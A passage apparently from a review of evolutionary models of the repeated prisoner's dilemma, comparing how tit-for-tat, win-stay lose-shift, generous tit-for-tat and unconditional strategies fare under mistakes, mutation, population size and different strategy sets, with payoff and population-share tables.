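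Mistakes have a different effect in this setting than in the finite populations studied in 2007. Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017), in *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*, studied the replicator equation with mistakes but no complexity cost, and found a mixture with equal shares of ALLC and ALLD. With b = 5, c = 1 and one mistake in 100 moves, ALLC and ALLD each make up 40 per cent of the population and TFT makes up 20 per cent. The TFT share is almost exactly c/b, the share at which ALLC and ALLD do equally well. About half of all moves in this mixture are cooperative.

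Without mutation, a population near this mixture circles around it without getting closer or further away. A little mutation makes the population spiral towards the mixture. If c/b is below about one third, mutation also slightly favours ALLC over ALLD. A population of only ALLD is also stable, but in numerical tests with c/b below about 0.8, every starting mixture that Baek and colleagues tried gave the same long-run averages. Their starting mixtures had at least 10 per cent of each strategy, so these tests don't show what happens when TFT is almost extinct. They found no such symmetry between ALLC and ALLD in the Moran process for finite populations.

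Finite populations can also keep cycling where the equations predict a stable mixture. Bladon and colleagues examined this with the 2005 payoffs and a complexity cost of 0.8. Let u now be the chance that an offspring adopts each of the other two strategies. When u is below about 0.0016, the mixture is unstable but a state close to all-ALLD is stable. Between 0.0016 and 0.005, both are stable. Above 0.005, only the mixture is stable, because mutation supplies enough other players to prevent ALLD from staying dominant.

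A population pushed slightly away from the stable mixture spirals back towards it. Random births and deaths keep disturbing the population, which sustains an uneven cycle of cooperation and defection near the spiral's natural frequency. The cycle's amplitude is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the population size, so a population 100 times larger has swings one tenth as wide. The cycles were still clearly visible in simulations with 10,000 to 12,000 players. Bladon and colleagues tried four rules for reproduction and imitation, and all four produced cycles, though their frequency and regularity differed.

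These cycles can start before a TFT population has lost nearly all its reciprocators. All three strategies stay in the population, and mutation replenishes any that become rare. An observer who watched for much less than a full cycle could mistake a temporary rise in ALLC for lasting cooperation.

### Whether any strategy can resist indirect invasion

A neutrally stable strategy can still be invaded indirectly, because neutral stability covers only one newcomer at a time. Matthijs van Veelen therefore proposed a stricter condition called robustness against indirect invasions. A strategy meets it if no series of neutral newcomers can open the way for one that selection favors. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is robust, and every robust strategy is neutrally stable, but neither statement holds in reverse. TFT, for example, is neutrally stable but not robust.

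A more complicated reciprocator would not solve the problem. García and van Veelen proved that when another round is likely enough and every strategy is available, no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is robust. For every Nash equilibrium, there is a neutral newcomer that lets in another strategy. If the residents always cooperate with each other, for example, the neutral newcomer can cooperate as they do but leave some kind of defection unpunished. The other strategy can then exploit it by defecting in that way.

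The theorem also covers defection. In a population of ALLD players, suspicious TFT also defects in every round, so it can spread by chance. At δ = 0.9, a single TFT player earns more than the residents once suspicious TFT makes up more than about 5 per cent of the population.

The result assumes that players carry out their strategies without mistakes. When players do make mistakes, some strategies are evolutionarily stable, and therefore robust against indirect invasions. The theorem also shows only that a path to invasion exists, not how long the invasion will take. The first newcomer has to arise and drift far enough, and the second has to arrive before the first disappears.

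The length of a simulation therefore matters. According to García and van Veelen, Axelrod's evolutionary simulations, with 20 players who remembered three rounds, ran for only 50 to 150 generations but already showed cooperation collapsing and reciprocators later replacing defectors. Kristian Lindgren's simulations allowed memories of up to five moves, ran for up to 90,000 generations and showed similar cycles. David Fogel represented strategies as finite automata with up to eight states. Cooperation emerged from defecting populations, but most of his runs lasted 200 generations and the longest about 1,000, too few to test whether cooperation would later collapse.

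García and van Veelen designed algorithms to compare such simulations with the theory. One identifies when a population moves from one common strategy to another, even though mutants constantly appear. Another checks whether the common strategies are Nash equilibria. As the theory predicts, their simulated populations moved between equilibria with different levels of cooperation. They argue that this instability persists however strategies are represented, and that giving players more sophisticated reasoning may do little to stop the cycles. In their view, the level of cooperation depends more on which new strategies mutation produces and how often.

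## Reciprocators that exploit unconditional cooperators

ALLC can enter a TFT population because TFT players gain almost nothing from meeting someone who never retaliates. If they did gain from such meetings, selection would remove ALLC instead of leaving its spread to chance. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) players do gain from them, using a rule hardly more complicated than TFT's. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund called this strategy Pavlov and reported its unexpected success in evolutionary simulations.

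### One mistake between WSLS and ALLC

Suppose that a WSLS player and an ALLC player are cooperating when the WSLS player defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | WSLS's move | ALLC's move | WSLS earns | ALLC earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | D (mistake) | C | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | D | C | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | D | C | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | C (mistake) | C | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | C | C | 4 | 4 |

When WSLS defects against ALLC by mistake, it earns 5, so it keeps defecting while ALLC keeps cooperating. If ALLC defects by mistake instead, WSLS earns −1, switches to defection, and earns 5 once ALLC cooperates again. The exploitation ends only after another mistake. If WSLS cooperates by accident, it earns 4 and keeps cooperating. If ALLC defects by accident, both earn 0 and WSLS switches back to cooperation.

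Any mistake therefore starts the exploitation if the two are cooperating and ends it if WSLS is already exploiting ALLC. In a very long game with rare mistakes, the two cooperate in half of the rounds and WSLS exploits ALLC in the other half. WSLS averages b − c/2, or 4.5 a round, and ALLC averages b/2 − c, or 1.5.

Two WSLS players recover quickly from the same mistake. The player who defected earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns −1 and switches to defection. Both then earn 0, and both switch to cooperation. Each mistake lowers the pair's total payoff by 12, so with one mistake in 100 moves each player averages 3.88, close to the b − c they would earn without mistakes.

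If x is the share of WSLS in a population that otherwise consists of ALLC, WSLS earns more than ALLC by

(bx + c(1 − x))/2

per round. This is 2.5 when almost everyone plays WSLS and 0.5 when almost everyone plays ALLC. Selection therefore opposes ALLC at every mixture, whereas in a TFT population with mistakes it favours ALLC until TFT has almost disappeared.

WSLS can resist ALLC only if players sometimes make mistakes. Without mistakes, the two strategies earn the same payoff, as do any two strategies that never defect first, so ALLC can spread by drift. The defence is weak if mistakes are rare and games are short. The next table gives average payoffs per round when nearly everyone plays WSLS.

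| Expected rounds | WSLS, 1 mistake in 100 moves | ALLC, 1 in 100 | WSLS, 1 in 10,000 | ALLC, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.89 | 3.32 | 3.999 | 3.991 |
| 100 | 3.88 | 2.01 | 3.999 | 3.904 |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 1.57 | 3.999 | 3.286 |

### What WSLS loses to defectors

Against ALLD, WSLS cooperates and earns −1, changes to defection and earns 0, and then changes back because 0 also counts as a loss. It keeps cooperating in every other round. TFT loses only the first round to a defector, but WSLS loses c/2 per round for as long as the game lasts, while ALLD gains b/2. The payoffs per round in very long games with rare mistakes are:

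| | against WSLS | against ALLC | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| ALLC | 1.5 | 4 | −1 |
| ALLD | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |

A WSLS population resists a lone defector if b − c > b/2, or b/c > 2. In shorter games the condition also involves δ. A WSLS player who defects once gains c immediately but loses b − c in the next round, when both players defect. Defecting therefore lowers the player's total payoff if δ > c/(b − c). This threshold is 0.25 in the running example, compared with 0.2 for TFT. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive the same threshold for agents that learn from their own rewards. They also find that TFT is not a stable outcome of such learning, because an agent that values future rewards enough learns to play ALLC against it.

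The payoffs in Axelrod's tournaments (5, 3, 1 and 0) narrowly fail the general condition for WSLS, 2R > T + P, because both sides equal 6.

Resisting a lone defector is easier than displacing a population of them. If x is the share of WSLS and everyone else plays ALLD, WSLS earns x(b − c) − (1 − x)c/2 and ALLD earns xb/2. These are equal at

x = c/(b − c)

WSLS spreads against ALLD only when its share of the population is above a threshold, and declines below it. The threshold is a quarter of the population for b = 5, half for b = 3, two thirds for b = 2.5, and the whole population for b = 2. In very long games, however, TFT can overtake ALLD from a share close to zero.

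In a large finite population with very rare mutation, the strategy that is harder to displace eventually prevails. Under weak selection, WSLS prevails if its threshold is below one half, which requires b/c to exceed 3. Imhof and colleagues calculated that this critical ratio rises to about 3.6 under strong selection, because selection depends on relative fitness and a given payoff disadvantage therefore matters more among defectors, who earn little, than among cooperators. Adding ALLC leaves the critical ratio under weak selection at 3, because ALLC does worse than ALLD at every mixture and can't help to displace it.

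### How TFT helps WSLS

When Imhof and colleagues added TFT as a fourth strategy, the critical b/c ratio fell to 2 for any intensity of selection. TFT can invade a population of defectors and then give way to WSLS, so WSLS no longer has to invade defectors itself. A lone WSLS player in a TFT population earns about as much as the residents, but two WSLS players earn 4 from each other while TFT players earn only 2. WSLS therefore only has to keep ALLD out once established, which requires b/c > 2.

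In a population of 100 with b = 5, w = 0.1 and very long games with rare mistakes, a lone TFT player has a 3.6 per cent chance of replacing ALLD, and a lone WSLS player only 0.9 per cent. Once TFT has taken over, a lone ALLC player has a 14 per cent chance of replacing it, and a lone WSLS player 3.3 per cent. A lone WSLS player then has about a 6 per cent chance of replacing ALLC, whereas a lone defector replaces WSLS only about once in 5,000 attempts. If all four strategies arise equally often, the population spends about 99 per cent of the time at WSLS. Without WSLS, it spends 58 per cent of the time at ALLD.

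Imhof and colleagues calculated long-run shares for lower benefits, with c = 1, 10,000 players and extremely rare mutation. They then added GTFT with three values of q, the probability of overlooking a defection. The table gives the shares in per cent, leaving out TFT and ALLC, which together never reached 2 per cent.

| b | Without GTFT | GTFT with q = 1/10 | GTFT with q = 1/3 | GTFT with q = 1/2 |
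|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | ALLD 97.4, WSLS 0.8 | ALLD 35.9, WSLS 0.4, GTFT 63.3 | ALLD 94.8, WSLS 0.5, GTFT 3.8 | ALLD 97.8, WSLS 0.4, GTFT 0.8 |
| 2 | ALLD 92.0, WSLS 6.1 | ALLD 30.3, WSLS 2.0, GTFT 67.4 | ALLD 45.7, WSLS 5.0, GTFT 48.8 | ALLD 89.1, WSLS 3.9, GTFT 6.1 |
| 2.5 | ALLD 3.4, WSLS 96.5 | ALLD 3.4, WSLS 94.5, GTFT 2.1 | ALLD 2.0, WSLS 92.9, GTFT 5.1 | ALLD 2.1, WSLS 95.7, GTFT 2.2 |
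| 3 | WSLS 100 | WSLS 100 | WSLS 100 | WSLS 100 |

At b = 2.5, WSLS would need two thirds of the population to overtake ALLD directly, but with TFT present it makes up 96.5 per cent of the population in the long run. At b = 1.5 and b = 2, WSLS can't keep defectors out, and only GTFT sustains much cooperation. For this, q must be below the generosity limit 1 − c/b, which is 1/3 at b = 1.5 and 1/2 at b = 2. When q equals the limit, GTFT makes up only 4 to 6 per cent of the population.

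The choice of four strategies favours WSLS. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies compete in a population of 100. With b/c = 5 and moderate selection, WSLS is still the most common, but its share is only 26 per cent, against 10.9 per cent for ALLD. When the cost rises to 60 per cent of the benefit, WSLS falls to 7.8 per cent and ALLD becomes the most common at 26.6 per cent. With strong selection and a low cost, WSLS comes close to 100 per cent.

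The same paper describes a more cautious version of WSLS, which cooperates after mutual defection only with probability x. Defectors then receive help in x/(1 + x) of the rounds instead of half, so this version can resist ALLD even if b/c is below 2, provided x is less than b/c − 1. It also exploits ALLC, but more tolerant players, with a higher x, can still invade by selection because cautious players take longer to recover from mistakes among themselves. When benefits are low, this moves the population back towards the version that ALLD can exploit.

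### When players take turns

WSLS corrects mistakes only if players move simultaneously. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues studied a game in which players take turns in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013). In this game, neither two WSLS players nor two TFT players return to cooperation after a mistake. Among the 26 strategies that need at most two states, the most successful was Forgiver, which answers a defection with a single defection and then cooperates again, whatever the other player has done in the meantime. Two Forgiver players recover within three rounds.

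Forgiver helps defectors in every other round, as WSLS does in the simultaneous game, and its threshold is similar. For very long games, Zagorsky and colleagues found that Forgiver resists ALLD if

b/c > (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε)

where ε is the chance of a mistake per move. The threshold is 2 for very rare mistakes and about 2.3 for one mistake in 20 moves.

Forgiver doesn't keep unconditional cooperators out. These are the total payoffs over 100 rounds for b = 3, c = 1 and one mistake in 20 moves:

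| | against Forgiver | against ALLC |
|---|---|---|
| Forgiver | 174.8 | 194.3 |
| ALLC | 177.2 | 190.0 |
| WSLS | 169.1 | 230.9 |
| ALLD | 148.4 | 280.0 |

A lone ALLC player earns slightly more than the Forgiver players around it, so selection favours its spread. With only these two strategies, ALLC would rise to about 36 per cent of the population. But ALLD earns more than Forgiver once ALLC exceeds about 24 per cent, so defectors could invade the mixture. WSLS earns more than Forgiver once ALLC exceeds about 13 per cent, and by exploiting ALLC it can keep ALLC below the level at which defectors could invade.

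The equilibrium that Zagorsky and colleagues found fits this calculation. Forgiver made up 82.6 per cent of the population, TFT 4.1 per cent and WSLS 0.4 per cent. The remaining 12.9 per cent played ALLC or one of three similar strategies that cooperate unconditionally after the first few moves. WSLS would die out if all the other players used Forgiver, and survives only because it can exploit the unconditional cooperators.

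Of 10,000 random starting mixtures, 77 per cent led to this equilibrium, 18 per cent to Grim and 5 per cent to ALLD. At b = 5, 93 per cent led to a similar alliance. At b = 2, only a third led to an equilibrium with Forgiver, and that equilibrium contained Grim and TFT instead of unconditional cooperators and WSLS. More frequent mistakes increased the share of unconditional cooperators in the alliance but made the population less likely to reach it. The alliance withstood continual mutation among the 26 strategies, although Zagorsky and colleagues caution that its stability depends partly on this limited set.

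### Exploiting ALLC without helping ALLD

A longer memory can remove WSLS's weakness against defectors. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, looked for strategies that restore cooperation with their own kind after a mistake, prevent any opponent from repeatedly exploiting them, and earn more than ALLC when they meet it. Four of the 65,536 deterministic strategies with a memory of two rounds meet all three requirements, and none with a shorter memory does.

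The strategy that Yi and colleagues recommend normally plays TFT. After defecting by mistake, the player does the opposite of the other player's last move until cooperation resumes or the other player defects twice in a row. If both players use the strategy, they return to cooperation after three rounds and share the loss equally. ALLC always cooperates, so a player who defects against it by mistake keeps defecting.

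Only the player's own mistakes start this exploitation, but either side's mistakes can end it, so it takes up a third of the rounds in a very long game with rare mistakes. ALLC earns about 2.3 per round, more than the 1.5 it earns against WSLS but much less than 4.

Yi and colleagues tested the strategy against all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies under the replicator equation with a little mutation. They set b/c to 2, the threshold above which WSLS resists ALLD. The new strategy took over almost the entire population from 99.3 per cent of 4,854 starting mixtures. This is strong evidence that it does well against simple rivals, but the test did not include the other strategies with a memory of two rounds.

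In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) extended the search to deterministic strategies with a memory of three rounds. About 7 trillion of the 18 quintillion such strategies restore cooperation among themselves and never earn less than their opponent in the long run. Only 61 per cent of these also exploit ALLC, so a strategy can be fully protected against defectors and still let ALLC drift in.

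*Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons* (2018), which applies the same requirements to group dilemmas, points out that even when the residents exploit ALLC, it can still invade indirectly through a third strategy. If the residents don't exploit this third strategy, it can spread by chance, and ALLC may then be able to spread among its players.

### Whether exploiters count as cooperative

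WSLS is cooperative by the usual definitions. Hilbe and colleagues class it as a partner if cooperation is valuable enough and games last long enough. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies* calls a strategy a self-cooperator if its players almost always cooperate with each other when mistakes are rare. WSLS is a self-cooperator and Grim is not, although they differ only in what they do after mutual defection.

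Neither definition covers how a player treats someone who never intends to defect. With one mistake in 100 moves, WSLS exploits an ALLC partner for about 50 rounds at a time, and each of those rounds lowers the partner's payoff by 5. GTFT would return to cooperation immediately after its own mistake. It is therefore reasonable to call a WSLS population cooperative, but misleading to suggest that its members cooperate with everyone who cooperates with them.

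A memory-one player can't drop the exploitation of ALLC and keep the rest of WSLS, because defecting again after defecting against a cooperator both exploits ALLC and corrects mistakes between WSLS players. When one of two WSLS players defects by mistake, it defects again in the next round while the other retaliates, and then both return to cooperation. If the first player cooperated in that round instead, the two would take turns defecting, as TFT players do.

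This defence lowers the population's average payoff mainly while both strategies are common. A WSLS player and an ALLC player together earn 6 per round instead of 8, so if each strategy makes up half of the population, the average payoff falls from 4 to 3.5. ALLC players bear the whole loss, averaging 2.75 while WSLS players average 4.25. Most of the loss disappears as ALLC does. With one mistake in 100 moves, players in an all-WSLS population each earn 3.88 per round. Players in an all-ALLC population would each earn 3.96, but any defector who arrived could exploit them.

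## How mutation, population size and the choice of strategies change the outcome

TFT and GTFT don't exploit unconditional cooperators as WSLS does, but they lose less to defectors than ALLC does. If some defectors are always present, this difference gives the reciprocators an advantage over ALLC, which would otherwise do equally well, and selection then opposes ALLC's spread. How well this limits ALLC depends on how common defectors and mistakes are, and on the size of the population.

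### How a few defectors break the tie

If a share z of the population always defects and no one makes mistakes, TFT earns 9z more than ALLC in a game that averages ten rounds. With 1 per cent defectors, TFT earns 39.59 and ALLC earns 39.50.

Chance can easily outweigh such a small advantage. The next table shows how likely a single ALLC player is to replace all the TFT players in a Moran process with w = 0.01 if defectors stay fixed at 1 per cent of the population.

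| Population size | Defectors | ALLC's chance of replacing TFT | Chance if the two tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.98 per cent | 1.01 per cent |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.072 per cent | 0.101 per cent |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0001 per cent | 0.0101 per cent |

In a population of 100, defectors have almost no effect on the chance that unconditional cooperators (ALLC) take over. In a population of 10,000, defectors reduce that chance to about a hundredth of the neutral value, because ALLC has to spread to far more players while selection against it is just as strong.

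Mistakes weaken this defence because reciprocators then lose payoff by retaliating against each other. The next table shows what share of the population has to defect before reciprocators earn as much as a rare ALLC player in very long games.

| Reciprocator | 1 mistake in 100 moves | 1 mistake in 10,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 66 per cent | 67 per cent |
| GTFT with q = 0.1 | 23 per cent | 0.35 per cent |
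| GTFT with q = 0.3 | 7 per cent | 0.08 per cent |
| GTFT with q = 0.5 | 3 per cent | 0.03 per cent |

A little generosity removes most of the losses from retaliation, so GTFT needs far fewer defectors than TFT to resist invasion by unconditional cooperators, especially when mistakes are rare. Shorter games also reduce the share of defectors needed. With ten rounds on average and one mistake in 10,000 moves, 0.35 per cent is enough for TFT too.

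### Individuals who cannot cooperate

A TFT population normally eliminates defectors, so this defence needs a source of defection that selection can't remove. In *Evolution of cooperation between individuals* (1999), Lotem, Fishman and Stone proposed that individuals who can't help, for example because they are ill or young, could be that source. Biologists call them phenotypic defectors because they defect due to their condition, not an inherited strategy. Lotem and colleagues studied indirect reciprocity, in which individuals help those with a reputation for helping others. In 2001, Tom Sherratt and Gilbert Roberts applied the idea to reciprocity between partners who meet repeatedly.

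Suppose that every player has the same chance z of being unable to cooperate, whether they play TFT or ALLC. TFT and ALLC players who can't cooperate earn the same, so the strategies differ only when a player who can cooperate meets one who can't. TFT's total advantage over ALLC is 9z(1 − z), or 0.81 if 10 per cent of players can't cooperate. Those players may gain from defecting, but their offspring and imitators acquire TFT or ALLC, so defection doesn't spread. They protect TFT against ALLC but also reduce cooperation, since both members of a pair can cooperate only 81 per cent of the time.

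Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, examined a broader kind of variation that players don't pass on. In their model, a player sometimes used a random reactive strategy in place of the inherited one. When the inherited strategies were ALLD, GTFT and ALLC, this variation produced high levels of cooperation at a cost-to-benefit ratio (c/b) of 0.6, but never raised cooperation above one half at 0.7. Mutations that others could copy raised cooperation more, particularly when c/b was high.

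### When mutation supplies the defectors

Mutation also steadily supplies defectors, but it adds ALLC players too. Suppose a share u of all births in a very large population produces ALLD players, the same share of TFT births produces ALLC players, and there are no mutations in the other direction. If u is small, TFT's share settles at about 35 per cent. Without the defectors, it would eventually fall below the 22 per cent that keeps ALLD out of ten-round games.

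As unconditional cooperators (ALLC) spread, defectors do better and become more common. This strengthens selection against ALLC, so tit-for-tat (TFT) stops declining. The level at which TFT settles doesn't depend on the mutation rate u, since a higher u adds ALLC players and defectors in the same proportion.

Tkadlec and colleagues tested the effect of mutation with a much larger set of strategies. They simulated populations of up to 200 players who used reactive strategies in infinitely long donation games. In each generation, every player adopted a random strategy with probability u. Otherwise, the player compared payoffs with a randomly chosen role model and possibly imitated that player.

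When mutation was extremely rare, populations cooperated little if c/b exceeded one half. With a mutation rate of u = 0.01, populations of 100 and 200 cooperated at high rates even when c/b was well above one half. For 100 players, Tkadlec and colleagues found that the best mutation rates were 1 to 3 per cent for reactive strategies and 3 to 5 per cent for memory-one strategies. They saw a similar pattern among deterministic strategies with a memory of two rounds, although cooperation hardly evolved at the highest costs.

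Raising the mutation rate u can increase or reduce cooperation. When u = 1, every change of strategy is random, and reactive players cooperate half the time on average. As u falls from 1, cooperation first drops close to zero, because defectors exploit the random strategies that keep appearing. Cooperation then rises steeply at u of about 0.1, peaks near 0.01 and approaches zero again around 0.0001. The exact values depend on the cost of cooperating and the population size.

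To explain this pattern, Tkadlec and colleagues reduced the model to ALLD, ALLC and GTFT (q = 0.1), with 100 players and c/b = 0.7. With mutation rates between about 2.5 and 6 per cent, most players used GTFT and about 90 per cent of moves were cooperative. Below 0.4 per cent, almost everyone defected almost all the time.

At this cost, defectors can invade a population of generous tit-for-tat players (GTFT) once unconditional cooperators (ALLC) make up 22 per cent of it. Frequent mutation makes ALLC less likely to reach that share because it adds defectors, and GTFT loses less against them than ALLC does. Mutation also helps cooperation to return, since GTFT needs about 26 per cent of the population to spread among defectors and new GTFT mutants help it to get there.

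Replacing ALLC with a second copy of ALLD made cooperation approach 100 per cent, rather than zero, as mutation became rarer. This is strong evidence that ALLC causes cooperation to collapse in the three-strategy model, because GTFT faced the same defectors in both versions.

Tkadlec and colleagues also proved that cooperation disappears from this three-strategy model in very large populations if mutation is extremely rare, however low the cost of cooperating and however generous GTFT is. Because GTFT always loses something to ALLD, its chance of replacing ALLD falls exponentially with population size N, while ALLC's chance of replacing GTFT falls only as 1/N.

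Tkadlec and colleagues cite experiments in which people switched strategies at random far more often than models with extremely rare mutation assume. Such models may therefore underestimate cooperation.

### Larger populations and higher costs

In August 2026, Nowak extended this work to populations of up to 100,000. The 2023 simulations calculated each player's payoff against everyone else, which takes too long in large populations. In Nowak's model, each player instead chooses one random partner per generation, and several players may choose the same partner. All players then mutate or consider imitating someone. Letting each player choose up to 100 partners made almost no difference to the results.

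The main simulations used infinitely long games and strategies with a memory of one or two rounds. Every probability of cooperating ranged from 0.0001 to 0.9999, so no player was perfectly reliable. When a new strategy arose, each of its probabilities was equally likely to be the lowest value, the highest value or a random value in between.

Nowak examined memory-one players at a cost-to-benefit ratio (c/b) of 0.95. With b = 5, c is 4.75, so two cooperators earn only 0.25 each per round. Nowak counted a population as cooperative from when its average payoff rose above 90 per cent of the maximum until it fell below 70 per cent. With 1,000 players and β = 100, the population was cooperative more than 90 per cent of the time at mutation rates from 0.0003 to 0.04. With 100 players, cooperation peaked at a mutation rate of about 0.014, but the peak was much lower and narrower.

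Population size mattered just as much for players with a memory of two rounds. At about the same cost, the median payoffs were:

| Population size | Mutation rate | Share of the maximum payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 54 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 97 per cent |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 99 per cent |

In the donation game, these shares are also the rates of cooperation.

Cooperation remained high for c/b up to 0.997 in populations of 1,000 and 10,000, and almost disappeared at 0.998. Between 0.995 and 0.997, runs with the same parameters sometimes ended very differently. Larger populations and stronger selection (higher β) both favoured cooperation at these high ratios. At c/b = 0.99 with β = 10, cooperation failed in populations smaller than about 2,500 but reached 91 per cent with 100,000 players. A population of 1,000 was enough when β = 100. When selection was too strong, however, populations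 had difficulty escaping from defection.

At such a high cost-to-benefit ratio (c/b = 0.997), GTFT can forgive at most three defections in 1,000 without making defection profitable. Games must also last more than 333 rounds on average for cooperation to be stable. In a separate test across a range of dilemmas, Nowak found that games averaging 1,000 rounds gave almost the same results as infinite games. In ten-round games, no strategy could sustain cooperation once c/b exceeded 0.9.

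### Why diversity helps only in large populations

According to Nowak, populations usually stop cooperating because reciprocators drift into excessive leniency. A varied mixture of strategies can slow this drift in a large population. As evidence, Nowak measured how long cooperative periods lasted at c/b = 0.95 and β = 10. With 100 players, more frequent mutation always shortened them. With 1,000 players, they lasted longest at a mutation rate of about 0.0003, averaging roughly 50,000 generations, about 2.5 times as long as when mutation was very rare. With 500 players, moderate mutation lengthened them, but they remained slightly shorter than when mutation was very rare.

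This fits the calculation for TFT and ALLC, in which a 1 per cent share of defectors hardly slowed ALLC among 100 players but almost stopped it among 10,000. Nowak didn't remove ALLC and similar strategies to test the explanation, as Tkadlec and colleagues did in their smaller model, so part of the effect could have another cause. For example, mutants other than defectors might give less lenient players an advantage.

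Mutation also shortened the periods of defection in populations of every size. When mutation was very rare, these periods lasted about 80,000 generations with 1,000 players and 270,000 with 100. At a mutation rate of 0.005, they lasted only a few hundred generations, because new reciprocators arrived often enough to meet each other.

These results are consistent with the 2007 finding by Imhof and colleagues that large populations with mistakes mostly defect, because that model assumed extremely rare mutation. With 1,000 players, β = 100 and mutation rates below 0.0001, Nowak's populations also spent more time defecting than cooperating, so a large population isn't enough on its own for cooperation to predominate. At a mutation rate of 0.01, 1,000 players produce about ten new strategies per generation, so some variety is always present.

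Nowak's populations also did worse when every strategy had at least a 1 per cent chance of making the opposite move, especially in prisoner's dilemmas. This may be because mistakes make ALLC harder to hold back. In the calculations for GTFT with b = 5 and q = 0.3, holding back ALLC takes almost 90 times as many defectors when players make one mistake in 100 moves as when they make one in 10,000.

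The study also covered other social dilemmas, such as the snowdrift game, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Two players in this game often earn most by taking turns to cooperate. Populations of 1,000 players who remembered the last two rounds reached the maximum payoff in all 289 games that Nowak tested. Populations whose players remembered only one round reached it in prisoner's dilemmas but got stuck at lower payoffs in many snowdrift games.

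### Which strategies the model includes

Many standard results come from models with only ALLC, TFT and ALLD. Two of these three strategies always cooperate with their own kind, so players would cooperate two thirds of the time even if payoffs had no effect. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, called this set of strategies biased for that reason.

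A more systematic choice is to include every deterministic strategy that responds only to the other player's last move. Each consists of an opening move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection, so there are eight. Two of them, ALLC and TFT, always cooperate with their own kind. Averaged over all eight, players cooperate with their own kind half the time.

In their 2025 paper, García and Traulsen compared the three-strategy set with one that includes every strategy, using payoffs equivalent to a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. The smaller set overestimated cooperation, though they describe the effect of including every strategy as modest. Some strategies that modellers would usually leave out were common, and one that cooperates once and then always defects could be about as common as ALLD. Under very strong selection, TFT and ALLD were the most common strategies even in the larger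 set. They conclude that modellers can keep using the three-strategy set but should check their results against an unbiased one.

The bias depends on more than the number of cooperative and defecting strategies. The next table extends the earlier example of 100 players with very rare mutation, ten-round games and w = 0.01 by adding one strategy that behaves exactly like either ALLD or ALLC.

| Available strategies | Cooperation without selection | Cooperation with selection |
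|---|---|---|
| ALLC, TFT and ALLD | 67 per cent | 83 per cent |
| The same, plus a second ALLD | 50 per cent | 82 per cent |
| The same, plus a second ALLC | 75 per cent | 73 per cent |

When selection has no effect, every additional defecting strategy lowers cooperation and every additional cooperative one raises it. A model with ALLC, TFT and only one kind of defector can therefore overstate cooperation considerably if selection is weak. With selection, adding a second ALLD hardly changes cooperation because defectors can't invade TFT directly. Adding a second ALLC lowers cooperation by ten percentage points because it doubles the rate at which TFT gives way to unconditional cooperators. A model may therefore also overstate cooperation if it leaves out many of the ways reciprocators can lose the ability to retaliate.

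Mistakes can matter more than the number of strategies. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* adds anti-tit-for-tat to the three strategies and lets one move in 100 go wrong. The population then consists of ALLD players 61.9 per cent of the time. Removing anti-tit-for-tat would change little, and ALLD is also the most common strategy under weaker and stronger selection.

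Letting players randomize their moves can increase or reduce cooperation. Among reactive strategies, it increases cooperation when costs are low because it makes GTFT possible. When costs are high, it slightly reduces cooperation, because in deterministic models TFT mutants arise more often, so populations escape defection sooner. Among memory-one strategies, it reduces cooperation when costs are low. Populations then tend to settle on more cautious versions of WSLS, or on close relatives that ALLD can invade more easily.

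### Which mutants can arise

In most models, every strategy is equally likely to mutate into every other. García and Traulsen's 2012 paper compares this with a model in which a mutation changes only one of a strategy's three components: its opening move, its reply to cooperation or its reply to defection. In both versions, players can use all eight strategies, and mutation is rare.

TFT was then the most common strategy over a much narrower range of selection intensities, and ALLD overtook it under much weaker selection. Players also spent less time in fully cooperative populations.

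The number of changes needed to turn one strategy into another helps to explain this. TFT needs one change, in its reply to defection, to become ALLC. ALLD needs two to become TFT, in its opening move and in its reply to cooperation. ALLD can first become suspicious TFT, but that strategy has to spread by chance. TFT can therefore still lose its ability to retaliate, while the return from defection to TFT takes longer.

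The result depends on which strategies are close together in the mutation scheme. When García and Traulsen swapped the positions of two strategies in this scheme, a strategy that defects once and then always cooperates became the most common under strong selection. They regard such a swap as arbitrary, whereas changing one component at a time follows naturally from how the strategies work. We don't know which pattern best describes real mutations or the way people revise their behaviour.

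Nowak's results also depend on the type of mutation. When new strategies had uniformly random probabilities of cooperating, many games no longer reached the maximum payoff. Players with a memory of one or two rounds did well when each probability had a 20 to 40 per cent chance of taking the lowest value and the same chance of taking the highest. When only these two values were possible, players with a memory of two rounds still did well, but those with a memory of one round did not.

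*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies* contains a similar test with 100 players and rare mutation. Making extreme probabilities more likely raised cooperation only slightly when one move in 100 went wrong, but much more when one in 10,000 did, especially at intermediate costs. The successful players used very cautious versions of WSLS, which rarely cooperate except after mutual cooperation. With so few mistakes, more forgiving players had only a small advantage over them and could take a long time to spread.

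The outcome also depends on the rule for replacing strategies. *Evolutionary processes that resolve cooperative dilemmas* considers populations in which everyone uses the same memory-one strategy until a randomly drawn challenger replaces it. Some rules treat the resident and the challenger symmetrically and favour strategies that earn more against their own kind. The paper proves that under such a rule, a resident can be safe from almost every challenger only if it earns the maximum payoff against itself. In the donation game, one such resident is GTFT with a tiny amount of generosity.

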